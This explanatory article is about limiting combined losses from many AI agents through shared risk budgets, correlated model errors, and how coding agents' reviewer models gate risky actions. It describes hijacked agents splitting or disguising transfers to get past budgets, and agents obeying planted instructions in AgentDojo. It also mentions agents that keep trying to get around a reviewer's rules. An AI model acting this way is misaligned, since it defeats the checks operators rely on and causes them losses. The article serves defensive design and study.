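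Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is to deduct each order's likely residual loss, instead of its full price, from a shared budget. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the deduction is 52% of that value. This is the order's 95% value at risk (VaR), the loss that only one order in 20 exceeds. A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the budget.

Before an order goes out, the software reserves the order's assigned risk in three budgets at once: the agent's, its workflow's and the company's. If the order would exceed any of them, the software refuses it. If the order goes through, the reservation becomes permanent, and if the agent cancels it, the reserved amount returns to the budgets. Reserving first stops two agents from using the same remaining allowance. Trusted software identifies the type of action itself and sets the amount, assigning an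 unrecognised action the highest amount that might apply.

In 300 simulated runs, checks on single orders approved every order, and together the orders exceeded the company's limit every time, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a shared budget, the orders stayed within the limit in every run. Without it, the overrun grew with the number of agents, to 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000, while the shared budget still kept orders within the limit.

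The 48-fold figure depends heavily on the assumption that the limit stays at $250,000 as the number of agents grows, which makes the overrun rise in proportion. A company with a thousand purchasing agents would probably accept a larger daily loss. But whatever the limit, software that has access to only one order at a time can't determine how many others are on their way.

Stopping everything once losses appear is a poor substitute for a shared budget. When the company knew its losses instantly, it ended at 1.03 times its limit. When that information was delayed for as long as the burst of orders lasted, it ended at 2.2 times its limit, because the orders had gone out before the losses showed. The shared budget also limited theft. When hijacked agents split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones, the budget let through $459,000, no matter how small the transfers were.

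### What the shared budget blocks

The budget let through all the ordinary orders placed before the price alert, but only 14% of the orders in the burst. Some of the refused orders would have been good purchases, since the agents were reacting sensibly to real news. After the burst, the budget was used up, so even routine orders had to wait until it was renewed.

About half of the company's tolerance also went unused. The account charges 52% of an order's value, but the average loss is 25%, so a fully spent budget means an actual loss of about 0.48 times the limit. Doubling the budget to use the rest put 33% of simulated runs over the limit, because the average loss was then close to the limit and ordinary variation was enough to push losses past it.

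Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways to reduce the disruption. When a rogue workflow used up the shared budget, another that was working normally could complete only 48% of its work. Capping each workflow at 60% of the company's budget raised this to 89%. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra actions restored 93% of the work after a burst but added $75,000 of exposure. The results don't count this exposure as an overrun because a person approved it, but the company can still lose the money. A person who sees 50 requests after a price alert may also misjudge the market as the agents did.

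Because the budget renews, an attacker who spread the transfers over three budget periods got 72% of the money out. A longer period would stop this, but a single burst of activity could then block routine work for that whole period.

### When the prices are wrong

The account guarantees only that total charges stay within the budget. Whether actual losses also stay within it depends on the charges. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several kinds of error.

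| Error | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Charges half as high as they should be | 32% |
| Hijacked agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared shock cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same shock, with new prices after a tenth of the burst | 39% |

Halving every charge is equivalent to doubling the budget, which is why the first figure is so close to the 33% above. An operator would notice charges that are too high sooner, because at four times the correct level only 5% of the proposed value got through.

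The shared shock is the hardest case. If every agent buys the same goods at the same inflated price, the company may be unable to cancel or resell any of them. The average loss on an order is then 75% of its value, but the account still charges 52% and shows money left in the budget. Correcting the prices helps only if it happens almost at once, and a correction made after a fifth of the burst had passed made no difference.

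### Adding up uncertain losses

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use VaR because it is familiar to operators and easy to simulate, but they acknowledge that it can understate risks that add up, as it did for the two actions in the earlier example. Suppose 50 agents each take an action with an independent 4% chance of losing $100,000. The 95% VaR of each action is zero, so the account charges nothing and approves them all. But the expected total loss is $200,000, with a 32% chance of losing more than $250,000.

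With CVaR, each action would use $80,000 of the budget, its average loss over the worst 5% of cases. A budget of $250,000 would then cover three of the 50 actions. The combined CVaR of several actions is never more than the sum of their individual CVaRs, so even if all three actions always failed together, it would be $240,000, which is within the budget. However, the company would have to refuse the other 47 actions, most of which would have been harmless.

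Switching to CVaR would not have solved the problem of the shared shock. With the losses in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, it would raise the charge from 52% to about 60% of an order's value, still well below the 75% that the company loses on average during the shock. CVaR accounts for losses that happen together as long as the distribution of each loss is correct, but the shock changes those distributions.

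Designers could include shocks in the risk charge from the start. If one order in ten came during a shock like this, the CVaR charge would be at least 75%, enough to cover the average loss in a burst. But ordinary orders would carry that charge too, so the same budget would cover about 30% less business on a quiet day. Someone would also have to estimate how common such shocks are, and there may be little data on them.

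CVaR has another drawback for a running account. Chen points out that recalculating it at each step can produce assessments that contradict one another over time. Chen therefore uses entropic risk, which stays consistent from step to step, as the reference measure. It is defined as (1/γ) · log E[e^(γL)], where L is the loss and γ sets the degree of caution. However, two identical losses that always occur together carry more entropic risk than the sum of their separate charges, so adding up charges for many agents could again understate the danger.

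### Why many agents err together

Agents that share information or a model are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for such shared behavior in 38,452 recorded runs from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents with different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them then took the same external action, such as sending a message or a payment, and at least 48% did so for every instruction. In τ-bench, agents with the same task also tended to take the same external actions, but this is weaker evidence because a customer who asks for a refund should get one from every agent. Neither benchmark measures how much money the actions would lose together.

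Different models can behave alike even without an attack. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. If N agents each have a leftover part with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

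(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Going from one agent to 50 would therefore cut the variance by only about half, whereas it would cut it by 98% if the agents were independent.

More capable models had more strongly correlated trades, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. So a business that buys models from several suppliers may get less variety than it expects. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so they provide weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would.

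Correlation isn't harmful in itself. When Ross and colleagues simulated a market with accurate information, prices came closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. They then gave every model the same false commentary, which claimed the asset was worth 25–30% less than the displayed value. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the random traders.

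Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, analyze the same problem theoretically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue that when many agents run on one model, adding more agents can't reduce their combined CVaR below a certain floor. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of making an error, and the total loss is 100 if every agent makes it. If 1,000 agents err independently, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases is about 1.7. If they all run on one model and err together, it is 20, however many agents there are.

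Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only measures taken in advance, such as relying less on any one model, can lower this floor, and that monitoring can't. That follows largely from their model's assumption that a review can't stop an irreversible action. A shared budget that refuses actions in advance might stop one, but only if it estimates the action's risk correctly. They describe their numbers as illustrative and leave measuring real systems as an open problem.

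### How coding agents decide what needs approval

Coding agents already delete files, change databases and publish software for many users, so their settings show how developers limit risk in practice. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents now have a second model that can review actions in place of the user.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, normally starts interactive sessions in "auto mode", according to the company's guide *Permission modes* (as of November 2026). Reading files and editing them in the project folder mostly need no review. A second model, the classifier, checks most other actions before they run. By default, it blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It also blocks deleting a database or similar resource that Claude didn't create in the session, unless the user named it.

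Some of these rules depend on what the classifier can tell about the situation. It blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if the command names the folder with a variable whose value the classifier can't see. The classifier lifts the block once the agent writes out the exact path. This encourages the agent to find out what it is about to delete, as the check did in the database example.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits the files it can change and the network connections it can make. Codex needs approval to exceed those limits. Requests go to the user by default, but users can choose a reviewer agent instead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is meant to stop actions such as sending passwords to untrusted destinations or causing serious irreversible damage. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it sees, and that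 sessions using it stop for a person about 200 times less often.

The two reviewers receive different evidence. When Claude Code calls its classifier directly, it removes tool results so that a malicious web page can't influence the decision. The Codex reviewer receives relevant tool results and can run its own checks, though it rarely does. In the database example, the evidence that the database is live would be a tool result. A reviewer without such results is harder to mislead but has less information about what the action would do.

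Neither company's documentation describes a running total of risk, but both agents count refusals. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Codex ends its current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. These counts can reveal an agent that keeps trying to get around a rule, or a reviewer that doesn't understand the project. But they include only refused actions, which do no damage. A reviewer could approve 100 actions with a 1% risk each, as in the earlier example, and the count would still be zero.

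Agents do have running accounts for computing costs, but some check them too late. *Token Budgets* (2026) describes a widely available gateway, LiteLLM, that records the cost of each call to a model only after the call returns, and so exceeds its limit by the cost of the last call. *Agent libOS* (2026) reserves the largest possible amount before each call and corrects it afterwards, or charges the full amount if the outcome is unclear. It also charges every process above the one that made the call, much as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's software charges the agent, the workflow and the company. Software can measure how much text or computing time a call used, whereas the charge for deleting a database has to come from an estimate of what the company would lose.
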